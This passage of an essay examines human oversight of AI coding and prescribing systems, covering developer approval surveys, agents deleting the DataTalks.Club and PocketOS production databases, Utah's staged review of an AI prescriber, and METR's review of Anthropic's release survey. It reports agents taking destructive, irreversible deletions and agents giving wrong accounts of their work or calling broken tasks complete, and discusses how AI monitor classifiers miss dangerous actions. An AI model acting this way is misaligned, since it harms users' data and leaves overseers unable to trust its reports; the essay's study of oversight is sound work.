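An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after one where the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a fault-free task came in between. These groups are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

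Some developers carefully review the code their agents write but not the actions the agents ask to take. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent can read a secret key or send data to another company without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code would not reveal it.

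Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more approval prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions this way more often than others. The findings are self-reported, and the researchers discarded many survey responses because people had answered too fast.

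Reviewing AI output for months can be dull. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who each week read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments had any effect. Changes to the interface made the work more interesting but did not remove that doubt, because the tutors could not see whether their comments changed the assistant's behaviour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI grading, gave experts 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. The experts often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating.

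### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with programming courses. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code to help move another website to Amazon's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude had recommended keeping the two sites separate, but he did not think that was worth the cost and trouble. He managed the sites with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy a whole system of servers and databases with one command. Before making changes, Terraform can list them for a person to check.

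A small setup mistake on a new laptop then left the software with a wrong record of which systems were real and which were safe to delete (Fortune, 2026). In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his alexeyondata newsletter, Grigorev writes that he let Claude Code list the changes and carry them out, and did not review the list himself. The agent later deleted the live course site when it should have removed only duplicates, along with two and a half years of records and their backups. He eventually recovered the database.

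Grigorev teaches Terraform, so lack of knowledge does not explain the mistake. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a series of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. An approval prompt before every command might not have helped, because he had already decided to trust the agent with the list. A lock on the live database would have stopped the deletion whether or not anyone was paying attention.

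In April, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The company was offline for 30 hours. A policy of watching the agent and stepping in would have been little use, because nobody could count on interrupting it in nine seconds.

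The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. Such a delay gives the data's owner 48 hours, instead of nine seconds, to notice an error and reverse the deletion.

### More code than people can read

The share of developers who use AI agents rose from 31% in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, as Wu and colleagues note. The average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's economic research. Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, an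 Infobae report on the company's October securities filing.

Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review this work instead of writing code. But an engineer who spent ten minutes a day reading new code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Some of that code is routine, and other software can test it. Still, 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line reading could not keep up with what agents produce.

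In the same survey, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. An employer who sees only the first figure may assign each engineer more agents, which would leave less time to check each agent's work.

### Approval in stages

Reviewers could check everything at first and less as the evidence builds up. Utah began a trial of this kind on 5 October 2026, with an AI system from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and then checks only a weekly sample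 for later patients.

The number of cases reviewed limits what each stage can show. If the doctor found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctor catches every error. If the doctor caught only half, the true rates could be twice as high, so the state should test the doctor as well as the software. It could do this by having doctors choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

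The weekly sample has to be large enough to detect a decline. If doctors checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose to 1%, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing an error in a given week. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using, but not for a drug that can do permanent harm with one dose.

Experienced Claude Code users also reduce their checks in stages, but each user decides when, usually without measuring how many errors they have missed. Utah's rule sets the stages in advance. A state could make such a rule even safer by specifying an error rate at which a doctor must approve every prescription again.

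### From a staff survey to a release

AI companies have to make a yes-or-no decision about a whole model when they release it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller case that the risk is acceptable when a model reaches a capability threshold. One threshold concerns the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which might greatly speed up the development of more powerful models.

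Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored too high on most of the company's tests of independent work for them to be conclusive. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's reasoning in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

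Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of them had never directly answered the question.

The doubt disappeared here much as it did when a Florida sergeant's search result became "a 93% match". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have ticked "Unlikely", and the company would have recorded a unanimous no. If missing a dangerous capability is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the earlier formula puts the threshold for extra safeguards at 9%. An answer of "below 50%" doesn't show whether the employee's estimate was above or below that threshold.

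Because the company contacted only the employees with worrying answers, it was also more likely to miss errors in the reassuring ones. Anyone who had misread the question and ticked "Unlikely" would not have heard from the company. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for a chance below 1%.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use can help in deciding whether to keep a model available, but it is not available before release. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, though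 it removed nothing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

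A wait is worthwhile if someone uses it to find out more. METR's official review of the Opus 4.6 case took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, so a similar review would just fit into 60 days. Meeting that limit would be much harder if the evaluators also needed months of public use to reach a conclusion.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). On this view, large companies would use regulation to protect their position. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates had already criticized an AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October, calling it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would have required the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model.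 A waiting period is similarly weak if nobody can extend it when the tests are inconclusive, because the company can then go ahead without an answer.

### How these reviewers compare with police, insurers and caseworkers

Allegheny County's staff caught bad scores because they had heard the phone call and could open the original records. An agent's user has one comparable advantage, knowing what they wanted. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Users are in a worse position when the agent has understood the task but made a technical error, especially if it is more capable in the subject than they are. A caseworker can read a family's file without special training, but a beginner can't tell whether 500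 lines of code handle every refund correctly.

AI agents also make errors less often than most of the systems that auditors have examined. Most of the fraud findings from Michigan's MiDAS system were wrong, so a clerk who read a few files carefully would soon have found a mistake. If one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who reviews every action will see 999 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The testers' refusal rate had fallen to 5% after 50 prompts.

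Having AI check AI can change those proportions. If 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block 83 of them at its March error rates, along with about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would have about 483 to check, and about one in six would be dangerous. That is a much more reasonable job, but the other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

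Filtering out harmless-looking actions doesn't guarantee that people will refuse the bad ones, either. In a third group in Yan's study, a model approved the harmless-looking actions and left people ten to review, seven of which went beyond the task. People still approved those seven 46% of the time.

The two AI models may also share blind spots. Anthropic's classifier in March and the agent it checked both ran on Claude models. The company made the classifier less dependent on the agent by giving it only the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's explanations.

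An agent can write a fluent argument for whatever it is about to do, whereas a similarity score comes without one. The classifier did worse on the test of real harmful actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. People usually see the explanations. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a customer of the coding company Replit accepted its agent's account of a deleted database, and later said that the account was wrong and he should have challenged it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

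In other ways, an agent's reviewers have an easier job than the police. The investigator in Robert Dillon's case allegedly left a phone call out of the file, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the reviewers of the Minab strike saw. An agent's software, by contrast, can record every command, its result and who approved it. However, only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

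Good records also let researchers repeat a decision. Anthropic could give its classifier the same 1,053 commands that people had already judged, and compare which ones the classifier and the people caught. A company can restore a copy of a project and run the same task again under different rules, which police can't do with an arrest. The company could then test whether its reviewers catch more errors when they see fewer prompts, or when they don't see the agent's explanation.

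The biggest advantage is that companies can often make an action reversible in advance. They can let an agent work on a copy, hold a deletion for 48 hours, or keep backups where the agent can't reach them. This lowers the harm of a wrong action and so, by the earlier calculation, reduces the need to check it beforehand. The reviewer can then spend more time on irreversible actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.
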